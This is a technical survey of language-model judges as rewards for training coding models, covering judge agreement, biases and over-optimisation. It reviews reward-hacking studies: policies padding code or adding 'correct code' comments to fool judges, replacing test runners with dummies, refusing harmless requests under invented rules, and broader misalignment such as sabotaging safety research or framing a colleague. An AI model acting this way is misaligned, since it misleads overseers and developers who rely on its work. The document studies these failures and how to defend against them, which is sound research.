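Cognition grades other companies' models on quality, but the reward for its own model has no separate term for it. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) gives the formula as

$$R = S - \lambda_e C$$

where $S$ is 1 if the rollout succeeds and 0 if it fails, $C$ is its cost, and $\lambda_e$ sets the size of the penalty at each level of reasoning effort. The check for success could include quality criteria, as FrontierCode's blockers do. But when two rollouts at the same effort level both succeed, the cheaper one always earns more. On the express-delivery task, a policy might save a few steps by writing out the rates again instead of looking for `shipping_cost`. If success meant only passing the tests, the duplicate code would get the higher reward.

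SWE-2, which Cognition made by further training Kimi K3, still improved on a benchmark that counts quality. It scores 5.8 points higher than Kimi K3 on FrontierCode 1.1 and 6.2 points higher on version 2.0, but these figures do not separate gains in correctness from gains in quality. Cognition also says that SWE-2 writes more complete solutions, and tests that catch more regressions. These are the vendor's own claims, the second from internal testing. The company also used earlier versions of SWE-2 to find weaknesses in its verifiers and tripled the number of training environments, so the reward formula was only one of several changes.

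The Qwen team discloses more about its judges. *The Verification Horizon* describes a reward based on tests, with penalties for cheating, for ordinary repository tasks. For web-design tasks, it describes a rubric that rewards quality, with criteria for appearance, layout, ease of use and function. A visitor to the finished page would notice these qualities, but a page can have all of them even if its code is very hard to maintain.

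## How well judges agree with developers

Before training a policy on a judge's scores, a trainer needs to know how accurate they are. Researchers test this by having people and judges score the same code and measuring how well they agree. The published results conflict. One study found almost no agreement, while another found that a judge and a person agreed more than two people did.

### Two measures of agreement

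Correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together, from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relationship. Weighted kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce, and it counts small disagreements less than large ones. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the common quadratic version, a disagreement between 4 and 5 counts one-sixteenth as much as one between 1 and 5.

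Suppose a developer gives four functions 1, 2, 3 and 4 out of 5, and a judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is 1, but the quadratic weighted kappa is only 0.71 because the judge scores every function one point higher than the developer does. This constant difference wouldn't affect GRPO, which subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward.

Weighting kappa can change the measured agreement a lot. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) compared a Llama judge's ratings of 100 code review comments with human ratings, and kappa was substantially higher with weighting than without.

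### Conflicting results

*Human-Aligned Code Readability Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ouédraogo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced CoReEval, a benchmark of 656 code snippets that people had rated for readability in three earlier studies. Ten language models scored the snippets from 0 to 20 under many combinations of prompts and settings. Their scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.25 for Java, 0.02 for Python and 0.00 for CUDA, a language for programming graphics processors. An older statistical model based on measurable features of the code did slightly better on Java, at 0.31.

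In contrast, Kadam found a kappa of 0.74 between a judge that controlled for length and Kadam's own ratings, compared with 0.63 between two human raters.

| | CoReEval | Kadam's study |
|---|---|---|
| Published | October 2025 | October 2026 |
| Judges | Ten models, six of them with 4 to 7 billion parameters | A judge that controls for length |
| Code | Snippets written by people | Programs written by language models |
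| Human ratings | Panels of students and developers | Kadam, who also designed the experiment |
| Measure | Correlation | Kappa |

The CoReEval figures combine all ten models, so weaker judges could mask a good one's results. On a five-point scale, Mistral Large's scores differed from the human ratings by an average of 0.56 points, and a small DeepSeek model's by 0.86. The human ratings also came from older studies, whose raters never saw the criteria in the judges' prompts. In Kadam's study, the people and the judge used the same five-point scale, and Kadam's ratings may reflect the same idea of good code as the judge's instructions. The higher kappa therefore does not show that the judge was more accurate than a person.

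The range of quality in the sample matters as well. If the true quality of the programs has standard deviation $s$ and the judge's errors have standard deviation $e$, the judge's scores correlate with true quality at

$$r = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + e^2}}$$

With $e = 0.5$, the correlation is 0.89 when $s = 1$ and 0.45 when $s = 0.25$. Kadam's programs came from several models and techniques, and ranking them by a simple count of analyser findings gave much the same order as Kadam's, so many of the differences were probably easy to see. Passing rollouts from one policy on one task are usually much more alike, so a judge could do well on Kadam's sample and still order a GRPO group poorly.

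### A retest with newer models

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) retested part of CoReEval with 2026 models, using 124 Java methods, each rated for readability by nine computer science students. It measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but can handle more than two raters. The table gives each rater's agreement with the median of the students' ratings.

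| Rater | Alpha |
|---|---|
| One student, against the other eight | 0.40 |
| Mistral Large, from the original study | 0.28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.17 |
| SE-Jury, several judging strategies combined | 0.46 |
| CodeVisionary, several agents that negotiate a score | 0.52 |

The three newer models agreed with the panel significantly less than a student did, and they did no better than Mistral Large, so the age of CoReEval's models does not explain its low figures. The two combined methods, both built on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, did not differ significantly from a student in their agreement with the panel. They were less dependable on other tasks. SE-Jury's alpha was below zero, which is worse than chance, when it rated the conciseness of code summaries.

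Mistral Large's agreement with the median of nine students' ratings was 0.28, below the fairer human baseline of 0.40, which comes from comparing each student with the median of the other eight. The students' agreement with one another was only 0.23, but using that as the baseline would make the judge look better than it is, because a median smooths out individual quirks and is easier to agree with than any one student.

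Alpha may also understate how useful the newer models would be in training, because it counts general leniency as disagreement. CoReEval's judges rated 65 per cent of snippets as readable, while people rated 44 per cent as readable. If the newer models are similarly lenient, they may rank code better than an alpha of 0.18 suggests.

### What human disagreement means for a single score

When people disagree, even an ideal judge cannot match their ratings perfectly. Suppose each rating combines a quality that everyone perceives with an independent personal deviation, and that two people's ratings correlate at $\rho$. A judge that knew the shared quality exactly would correlate with the average of $k$ people's ratings at

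$$r_{\max} = \sqrt{\frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}}$$

If we take the students' 0.23 as a rough value for $\rho$, the limit is 0.48 against one student and 0.85 against the average of nine. (The same assumptions predict 0.40 for one student against the other eight, which matches the measured value.) Disagreement among the students therefore accounts for only a small part of the newer models' poor results.

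Giving developers criteria does not remove the disagreement. In a survey reported in *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (2024), developers rated 120 AI-generated Java methods with guidance on what to look for, but their ratings still did not consistently align. Developers can also be inconsistent with themselves. *Personalized Code Readability Assessment* found that up to a third of the evaluations in existing readability data were self-contradictory.

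A single quality score therefore reflects average taste, and it is least reliable where people disagree. On methods where at least five of the nine students gave the median rating, the newer models had agreement scores (alphas) of 0.30 to 0.41, compared with 0.56 for a student. On methods where only three or four students gave the median rating, the models' alphas were all below zero, and a student's was 0.24.

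Narrower criteria should improve agreement, because developers are more likely to agree on whether a name describes its value than on whether a function is readable. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, three judge models agreed substantially with one another when they graded specific, self-contained criteria, though someone still has to choose which criteria matter.

Listing good criteria in a prompt may change a judge's explanations more than its scores. Ouédraogo and colleagues gave their judges six criteria drawn from research with developers, such as nesting and reading flow. The judges then mentioned nesting in 85 per cent of their explanations for ordinary Java code, up from 12 per cent, but their average error across all snippets barely changed, from 0.98 to 1.00 points. On Java test code, which has more regular conventions, the error fell slightly, from 0.88 to 0.83.

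### Names, comments and length

Low agreement shows that a judge makes errors, but not which features of the code cause them. To find out, researchers change one feature and see whether the verdict changes.

In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) altered programs without changing their behaviour. They took 200 programming-contest problems in each of five languages, with one correct and one incorrect solution to each. Six models then judged whether each solution was correct. The table gives the percentage of Python solutions that each of two models accepted.

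| Change to the code | GPT-4o, correct solutions | GPT-4o, incorrect solutions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, correct solutions | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, incorrect solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7 | 36.9 | 64.2 | 19.3 |
| The comment "correct code" | 92.2 | 49.0 | 82.8 | 34.7 |
| Variable names of 24 random letters | 87.3 | 44.6 | 73.0 | 31.0 |
| Comments that misdescribe the task | 60.5 | 17.5 | 48.7 | 14.5 |
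| A comment such as "I'm new to coding" | 79.6 | 29.0 | 53.2 | 13.2 |
| One unused function | 77.7 | 32.8 | 60.7 | 19.8 |

A two-word comment made Claude 3.5 Sonnet accept 35 per cent of the broken programs instead of 19 per cent. Random variable names also made Claude and Gemini 2.0 Flash accept more programs. For Gemini, names of two random letters were enough, and longer names had a stronger effect.

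Adding one unused function had no consistent effect, but larger additions did matter. Eight unused functions made the Python programs more than five times as long, and Gemini 2.0 Flash then accepted 53 per cent of the incorrect ones, up from 37 per cent. Asking the model to write test cases first weakened some of the biases, but its accuracy on unaltered code fell from 71.6 to 66.8 per cent.

All these judges were assessing correctness, which does not depend on names. Names matter for readability, so a readability judge might well penalise random ones, though Moon and colleagues did not test this. The results for comments are more worrying for a maintainability reward, because readability judges pay a lot of attention to comments. In CoReEval, comments made up 24 per cent of the readability features mentioned in judges' explanations, compared with 10 per cent for complexity and 8 per cent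 for clarity.

### Order, prompt cues and a model's own output

The order in which a judge sees two solutions can also change its verdict. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 judges on 5,352 pairs of correct and incorrect answers to programming tasks. Swapping the order changed accuracy by up to 14 per cent. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to choose the second answer, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected. Showing every pair in both orders and averaging the results, as Jiang and colleagues did for their main figures, balances out this bias.

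Scoring each answer separately avoids the problem but makes small differences harder to detect. QwQ-32B, an open model, gave the correct program a higher score in 46 per cent of code-generation pairs, a lower score in 7 per cent and the same score in the rest. When given both programs together, it chose the correct one 77 per cent of the time.

Text around the code can also affect judges' decisions. *Bias in the Loop* (2026) describes experiments that keep the code identical and change only the prompt, for example by giving one of two answers a long note that argues for its quality. Kadam's review reports that such cues change judges' decisions. It also cites research in which judges preferred longer explanations of code while developers preferred shorter ones.

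The evidence that judges favour their own output is less direct for code. Kadam cites research showing this bias in general-purpose judges, and *Bias in the Loop* includes a test for favouritism between models of the same family. The CodeUltraFeedback results are consistent with such a bias. Jiang and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy depended on which model had written the code, so style probably influences verdicts even when judges are asked only about correctness.

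Moon and colleagues tested judges from the GPT-4o generation, and CodeJudgeBench tested models up to Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. He, Shan and colleagues retested agreement with 2026 models as judges but did not repeat the experiments on names, comments, length or order. The sizes of those effects are therefore a poor guide to current judges, which could be more or less biased.

### Meta's Code Quality Score

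*A Note on Code Quality Score* (Wong, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) describes a related system that engineers at Meta have used in their daily work to check code changes and suggest improvements. It uses two fine-tuned Llama 3 models, one to detect common quality problems and one to critique model-generated code reviews. Hand-written rules then filter out incorrect or invented findings. Developers who use the system have reported a consistent weekly helpfulness rate of 60 per cent.

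This is good evidence that a model can find quality problems that working engineers care about. Another version of the paper, *A Note on the Code Quality Score System*, also reports high precision against internal human labels, meaning most of the problems the system flagged were real. But precision does not measure how many problems the system missed, and developers cannot easily rate comments they never received.

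A training reward needs more than this, because GRPO uses every score, while an engineer can ignore an unhelpful comment. Filtering out a doubtful finding saves an engineer some time, but in training it would give the policy full marks for faulty code if the finding was correct.

### Random and systematic error

A judge's score for a piece of code $x$ can be written as

$$s(x) = q(x) + b(x) + \varepsilon$$

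where $q(x)$ is the code's quality, $b(x)$ is the systematic error that the judge makes every time it reads that code, and $\varepsilon$ is random error that changes from run to run. Scoring the code $n$ times and averaging divides the variance of $\varepsilon$ by $n$, but leaves $b(x)$ as it was.

Repeated scoring therefore measures only the random part of a judge's error, which can be very small. In *SWE Atlas*, Claude Opus 4.5 graded the same 30 responses five times, and the average kappa between runs was 0.983. Random error was more noticeable in *Measuring how changes in code readability attributes affect code quality evaluation* (2025), where 9 to 15 per cent of executions gave varying scores.

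A consistent judge can still be badly wrong. *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?* (2026) tested a Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge whose repeated scores were almost identical, with a reliability of 0.959 out of 1. The judge gave 10 points out of 20 to a text that contained the expected severity labels but no code, while genuine answers averaged 14. Running the judge again would probably have produced much the same score. Comparing it with other models revealed more, since three judge models agreed only moderately, with an alpha of 0.544.

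GRPO cancels out systematic errors that affect every rollout in a group equally. Systematic errors do harm when they favour something that varies between rollouts and that the policy can learn to produce more often.

Suppose a judge adds 0.02 to the score of any function with a long comment, and its random error has a standard deviation of 0.05. In one pair of rollouts, the random error would usually hide the bonus. Over 400 pairs that differ only in the comment, the average difference is still about 0.02, but its standard error is only

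$$\frac{0.05 \times \sqrt{2}}{\sqrt{400}} \approx 0.0035$$

The bonus is now nearly six times the standard error. A training run can include far more comparisons than this, so the policy would likely learn to write long comments, even though a person checking individual scores would probably not notice the bias.

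## How trained models exploit judges

A policy can exploit a judge's systematic errors without information about the judge, because every training step shifts the policy towards whatever scored well.

### How an undeserved 0.1 spreads

Suppose some of the policy's solutions to the parcel task look like this:

```python
def shipping_cost(region, kilos):
    # Look up the rate for the region
    # Multiply the rate by the weight in kilos
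    # Add the handling fee
    # Return the total cost
    return kilos * RATE_PER_KILO[region] + HANDLING_FEE
```

Suppose every solution deserves a quality score of 0.7, but the judge adds 0.1 for comments that only repeat the code. In a group of four passing rollouts where one has such comments, GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58. These are the same advantages they would get under a pass-or-fail reward if only that rollout had passed.

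At first only a tenth of rollouts have such comments, so about a third of groups contain both styles. All of those groups push the policy in the same direction:

| Rollouts with comments | Groups of four with both styles | Average judge's score | Average real quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 34% | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 88% | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 34% | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| 100% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.70 |

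The average score rises by 0.09, but the code is no better. Once every rollout has the comments, GRPO can no longer compare rollouts with and without them, so the model keeps adding them unless something else discourages it.

The comments could even make the function worse. If they cluttered it so much that it deserved only 0.65, the judge would give it 0.75, which is still higher than 0.7. The average score would rise from about 0.705 to 0.75 while real quality fell from about 0.695 to 0.65.

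Training can favor the comments that mislead a judge most. Moon and colleagues also tested comments that presented the author as an expert. These raised GPT-4o's acceptance rate for incorrect Python programs by only 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for the words "correct code". A policy that occasionally wrote both kinds of comment would get more reward for declaring its code correct than for claiming expertise.

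### Over-optimisation

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines over-optimisation as the stage at which increasing the measured reward lowers the true reward. Gao, Schulman and Hilton at OpenAI made an early and influential measurement of it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, optimised policies against the smaller models, and tracked the large model's scores for the results.

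The large model's score, which they called the gold score, first rose and then fell. They described it with two formulas, one for best-of-n and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output has moved from where it started. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between the two formulas, but in both, $\alpha$ roughly sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how fast the damage grows. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. A trainer who sees only the smaller model's score cannot tell when the gold score has peaked.

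Larger reward models and more preference data gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. Penalising the policy for moving away from its starting point had much the same effect as stopping training early. The penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from that point, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

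Random error alone would not explain the fall. If a reward model's score were the true quality plus well-behaved independent noise, choosing outputs with higher scores would still raise true quality, though by less than the scores rose. A fall suggests errors that depend on what the policy writes, like the 0.1 for comments.

A ranker that does well at choosing among four answers has been tested under very little optimization pressure. Picking the best of $n$ answers gives a KL divergence of $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 0.64 for the four answers that Kadam's ranker chose from. Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000 answers, which gives about 10. KL divergences under best-of-$n$ and reinforcement learning are not directly comparable.

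### Longer web pages

*The Verification Horizon*, from the Qwen team, compares three judges as rewards for a policy that builds web pages. Two were static, scoring pages from their source code or fixed screenshots. With these judges, the policy learned to write more and more CSS and JavaScript because longer code raised the score.

The third judge had a program operate the page in a real browser. A planning model read the page's structure and the criteria, then wrote a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form. The browser carried them out and recorded what happened, and a judge scored the recording against the rubric. With this judge, the policy's output length stayed stable, and it scored higher on test tasks than with either static judge.

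The team shows the change in length only as a graph, but gives figures for a related experiment. It sampled four pages per task from a partly trained Qwen model, used the interactive judge to choose the best, and fine-tuned the model on those:

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| WebDev Human Eval, which people score | 78 | 84 |
| QwenWebBench, which is automated | 1509 | 1545 |

The human-scored gain is the better evidence, because the team also uses the interactive judge to grade QwenWebBench. Ratings on that benchmark could vary by up to 30 points when the team repeated parts of the process, so a 36-point rise is not much larger than the noise. Choosing from four candidates is also a mild test of whether the judge can be exploited, so the evidence that it resists exploitation comes from the reinforcement learning graph, not from this table.

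Before training, the static judge's ranking of eight models on 671 tasks correlated with the human ranking at 0.81 to 0.91, depending on which model did the judging. But the judge agreed with people on only 34 to 41 per cent of 15,698 individual comparisons between pages. Averaging over hundreds of tasks can hide errors on single pages, but those errors matter in training because GRPO learns from individual rollouts.

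The interactive judge can check whether a page responds to a click, and extra code does not change the result. A maintainability judge cannot easily do the same, because readability has no behaviour to observe. It has to read the source, and the policy exploited this by padding the source with extra CSS. The padding also makes the code harder to maintain, since somebody has to search through it to change a colour.

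### Credit that a stronger panel rejects

Models can still exploit a judge that grades with rubrics, as Scale AI found in experiments on medical and scientific questions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, using one language model as the judge. A panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then applied the same rubrics to the same answers, but the panel's scores did not affect the reward.

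They wanted to know how much of what the policy had just learned was real. Every 25 training steps, they found the criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had not marked as met at the previous check. For criterion $k$ on prompt $i$, let $N_{i,k} = 1$ if the credit is new in this way and $J_{i,k} = 1$ if all three panel members reject it. With $w_{i,k}$ as the criterion's weight,

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}\, J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}}$$

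Suppose the training judge, using the express-delivery rubric, newly credits a patch for clear names (weight 0.7) and for leaving unrelated files alone (weight 0.9). If the whole panel rejects the credit for names and accepts the other, the exploitation rate is 0.7 / 1.6, or 44 per cent.

The rate depended heavily on the training judge:

| Training judge | Agreement with panel | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
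|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | 76–83% | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak judge, most of the policy's new credits were ones that no panel member would give. This rate is a share of new credits, so part of its rise could come from honest improvements running out. But the policy also got worse on HealthBench, the medical benchmark with physicians' criteria. Its score peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end, reaching 0.316. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, exploited the weak judge about as much.

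Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three types, using GPT-5.4 to explain each case. The last column of this table gives invented examples of each mistake in the express-delivery task.

| Mistake | Share | Possible example in code |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion asks for a named multiplier and a test, and the patch has only the multiplier |
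| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The criterion asks for a comment on why express costs double, and the judge infers the reason from the name `EXPRESS_MULTIPLIER` |
| Matching the topic but not the exact requirement | 29.4% | The criterion asks for a test of island parcels, and the judge accepts a test of any express parcel |

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same for both judges and barely changed during training. A more accurate judge seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often.

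The training judge's score kept rising to the end of training, or nearly to the end, so it did not reveal the problem. Consulting the panel of three frontier models at every check is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign in the policy's own outputs. They had the policy answer with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely the same answers were without the rubric. This gap should shrink as the policy learns the rubric's criteria. It tracked the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak score.

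### A higher rubric score for a worse answer

Even a judge that applies the rubric correctly can reward the wrong thing. For the medical run with the strong judge, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the trained model's answers with the original model's. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when it judged without one.

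After training, the model's answers scored 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 2.91 points lower for conciseness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 0.85 lower for factual correctness. Overall quality fell by 1.02 points. About 90 per cent of the rubric weight was for things an answer should contain, and only 9 per cent was for things it should avoid or get right. During training, the share of criteria met rose from 27.6 to 42.5 per cent in the first group and fell from 51.6 to 49.6 per cent in the second.

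It is easier to list what an answer should mention than to list every way it could ramble or mislead. The figures fit that explanation but do not prove it, because nobody trained a comparison policy on rubrics with a different balance. In addition, language models, not doctors, gave the verdicts without a rubric, and each configuration had only one training run.

Medical answers are not code, and some of this would change. Tests can catch many factual errors, and scripts can check some criteria exactly. The mistakes in applying criteria seem likely to carry over, because they concern how a model compares a text with a requirement. So does the imbalance. "Has a docstring", "handles invalid input" and "includes tests" are easy to write and easy to satisfy by adding lines, whereas "contains nothing a maintainer would want to delete" is hard to break into checks. A policy could collect all the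 additions and produce a function three times as long as it should be. (A grader that only counts faults has the opposite weakness, as the REAL team found when its model handed in empty files.)

### Which biases a policy finds

With an ordinary judge, several biases act at once and nobody knows the true quality of an answer. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding known biases on purpose. Their test environment, CHERRL, computes

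$$\text{reward} = \text{ordinary judge's score} + 0.5 \times b$$

where $b$ is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen feature and 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, phrases that bless the reader, a fixed output format, and praise for the answer itself. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with each bias on two sets of tasks, instruction following and health questions.

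The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings. The exceptions were the blessings in the instruction-following tasks and the format in the health questions, perhaps because the policy hardly ever produced them there by chance. In the other six settings, exploitation began between steps 68 and 478. On instruction following, it began at step 116 for the favoured words, step 301 for the format and step 478 for self-praise.

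Wang and colleagues link this timing to how often the feature appeared in good answers early in training. The favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers than in failed ones, so ordinary learning made them more frequent even before the bias had much effect. Self-praise was more common in failed answers and spread late. This pattern comes from only six runs, but if it holds for code, a bias towards comments would be a bad one, because well-written programs often contain comments and the policy would produce many of them from the start.

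Exploiting a bias also reduced performance on an instruction-following benchmark. The three policies that did so scored between 23.7 and 27.3 per cent, while the policy trained without an added bias scored 33.3 per cent. Scores did not always fall on Arena-Hard, a benchmark on which another language model compares answers. The self-praising policy scored 10.5 there, higher than the 8.5 of the policy trained without the bias.

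A later study of mathematics problems predicted which flaw a policy would exploit first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, worked with judges that sometimes accept an empty gesture, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:", as a correct answer. For each such pattern they multiplied two numbers that anyone can measure before training:

$$\text{exposure} = \text{responses per step} \times \text{share that show the pattern} \times \text{share the judge accepts}$$

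With 256 responses per step, a pattern that appears in 2 per cent of them and fools the judge 60 per cent of the time earns about three rewards per step. One that appears in 0.2 per cent and fools the judge 90 per cent of the time earns about one every two steps. The policy exploited some pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but had the highest rate of fooling the judge in only six.

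An untrained policy almost never wrote these patterns, so Lyu and colleagues first planted them with a short round of fine-tuning. Runs without planted patterns showed no exploitation within 300 steps, so the natural risk from odd strings like a lone brace may be low. But coding models constantly write long comments, docstrings and defensive checks, so a judge's slight preference for them would affect many rollouts at every step.

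A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor guide to its safety. The policy exploited one judge in all three of its runs on hard problems, but exploited a less accurate judge in only one of three. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where an accepted trick was often the only rewarded answer in its group. A code-quality judge would probably have most influence on easy tasks where every rollout passes, but in both cases honest effort makes little difference to the scores within a group.

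### Reasoning judges and gains that were not real

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale tested whether a judge that reasons before it scores is harder to fool. They used general requests such as writing tasks and, like Gao and colleagues, used a strong model's scores as a stand-in for the truth. They trained smaller Qwen models to imitate the scores of this strong model, GPT-OSS-120B. Some of these judges scored at once and others reasoned first, and each judge's scores served as the reward for training a policy.

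When policies were trained with non-reasoning judges, their scores from the training judge climbed towards the maximum of 9, while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B rose and then dropped. Larger judges delayed the drop, but even one with 14 billion parameters did not prevent it. Giving that judge a rubric for each request did not prevent it either, although the rubric raised its already high agreement with GPT-OSS-120B from 0.88 to 0.90.

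When models were trained with reasoning judges, the scores GPT-OSS-120B gave them kept rising. This happened even with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge whose agreement was 0.86, lower than that of the non-reasoning judge that failed. At this point in the experiment, reasoning appeared to work.

A Llama policy with 8 billion parameters learned to refuse harmless requests, invent a rule that forbade them, and add an assessment that praised the refusal. Researchers found this pattern in all of the more than 100 answers they inspected. GPT-OSS-120B gave these answers high scores, and several rewrites of its instructions, including some aimed at this trick, did not prevent the exploit. GPT-4.1, the judge for Arena-Hard's creative-writing questions, also rewarded the exploit, giving the policy a score of 89.6 per cent, above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3.

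The policy had moved from exploiting the small judge to exploiting a weakness that the small judge shared with larger ones. Reasoning judges trained without access to GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning did not produce this effect, and their policies showed the familiar rise and fall. So the small judges may have learned the large model's blind spots along with its standards. Policies that started from two Qwen models did not do as well on Arena-Hard, so this does not always happen.

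Requiring code to pass tests would block this exact trick, because a refusal would fail any test suite. The self-assessment could still get through, because a comment that praises the code does not affect whether it runs. Many results on code quality rest on a second language model that took no part in training. The experiment makes this check less reassuring, since a policy can mislead both models if they rely on the same signals. Human ratings, or a later developer's success in changing the code, would be better independent measures.

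### From gaming graders to wider misalignment

A policy that pads its code to raise a judge's score gives the user worse code. Some AI safety researchers worry that a model trained on many such flawed rewards could learn to seek approval in general, including by deceiving the people who rely on it.

The best-known evidence comes from coding tasks in which tests, not a learned judge, determined the reward. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic taught models about ways to cheat, using invented documents or hints in prompts, and then trained them on coding environments that Anthropic used in practice. A typical cheat in such environments is to exit the program before any test can fail. According to the summary of this study in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*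 (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), the models that learned to cheat then misbehaved on unrelated evaluations, for example by sabotaging safety research and pretending to share their developers' aims.

Later researchers tried to repeat the result with models that anyone can download, and got mixed results.

| Study | Models | How the models knew of the cheats | Wider misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
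| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Anthropic's own | Documents or hints | Strong and consistent |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS | Documents, hints or both | In some runs |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | Hints, sometimes with documents on whether cheating is acceptable | Rose as cheating began |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120B | Found them in training | Almost none |

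Golechha and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, trained models that cheated consistently but showed misalignment inconsistently. In one evaluation, a model working as a trading assistant can expand its own role by framing a colleague for a fabricated compliance violation. Two trained versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model did so in 65 and 71 per cent of trials, but their average rates of misaligned behaviour across all the evaluations were only about 13 and 15 per cent. Versions of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model averaged about 6 per cent.

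In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) saw a clearer link between cheating and misalignment. They trained Llama on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so that passing usually meant cheating. Misalignment rose at about the time cheating began, and did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat. When the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable in this case, the model still cheated, but it scored about the same on the misalignment tests as models that had never cheated. Anthropic's study had found this too, though Golechha and colleagues saw no benefit from such prompts.

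Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, report the strongest evidence that learning to cheat need not lead to broader misalignment. Their models learned to cheat deliberately. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and in some rollouts it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success. Yet the models' results on the six evaluations from Anthropic's study were essentially unchanged. Both models could still become misaligned, and did when the researchers fine-tuned them on insecure code. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that telling a model about cheating beforehand, as the earlier studies did, may lead it to treat cheating as part of a malicious character. They also say their training may have been too short or too narrow to produce misalignment.

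All four studies rewarded models for passing tests, so none shows what happens when a policy exploits a judge of code quality. The prompt experiments suggest that it matters whether a model regards its behaviour as wrong. If so, padding may be fairly harmless, because writing longer comments breaks no rule and conceals nothing. A comment falsely claiming that every edge case has been checked is closer to the behaviour in these studies. It misleads the judge during training and, later, any developer who relies on it instead of checking.

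## Ways to make judges harder to exploit

A trainer who relies on a judge can change the rubric, change the judge, or watch the training run for signs of trouble. Researchers have tested versions of all three approaches, mostly on medical and scientific answers. The experiments on code measured correctness or cheating.

| Measure | Tested on |
|---|---|
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | Medicine, science, dialogue, writing |
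| Hiding some criteria at each step | Medicine, science |
| Attacking and repairing rubrics before training | General requests, plus pairs of answers that include code |
| A critic that names one likely fault | Biographies, correctness of code |
| Proposing tests to help a judge decide | Correctness of code |
| A second judge, and a warning sign from the policy itself | Medicine, science |
| A monitor that reads each rollout | Cheating on tests in repository tasks |

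None of these experiments measured maintainability, and some of the methods would suit it much better than others.

### Criteria that make up for each other

Under a weighted sum, points from easy criteria can make up for points lost on a critical one. Suppose a rubric for the express-delivery task has six criteria of equal weight. Four require the new function to call `shipping_cost`, name the multiplier, have a docstring and have type annotations. The other two concern the rest of the patch, and every patch in this table meets them. The last column gives the reward if the first four criteria earn points only when a patch meets all four.

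| New function | Weighted sum | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
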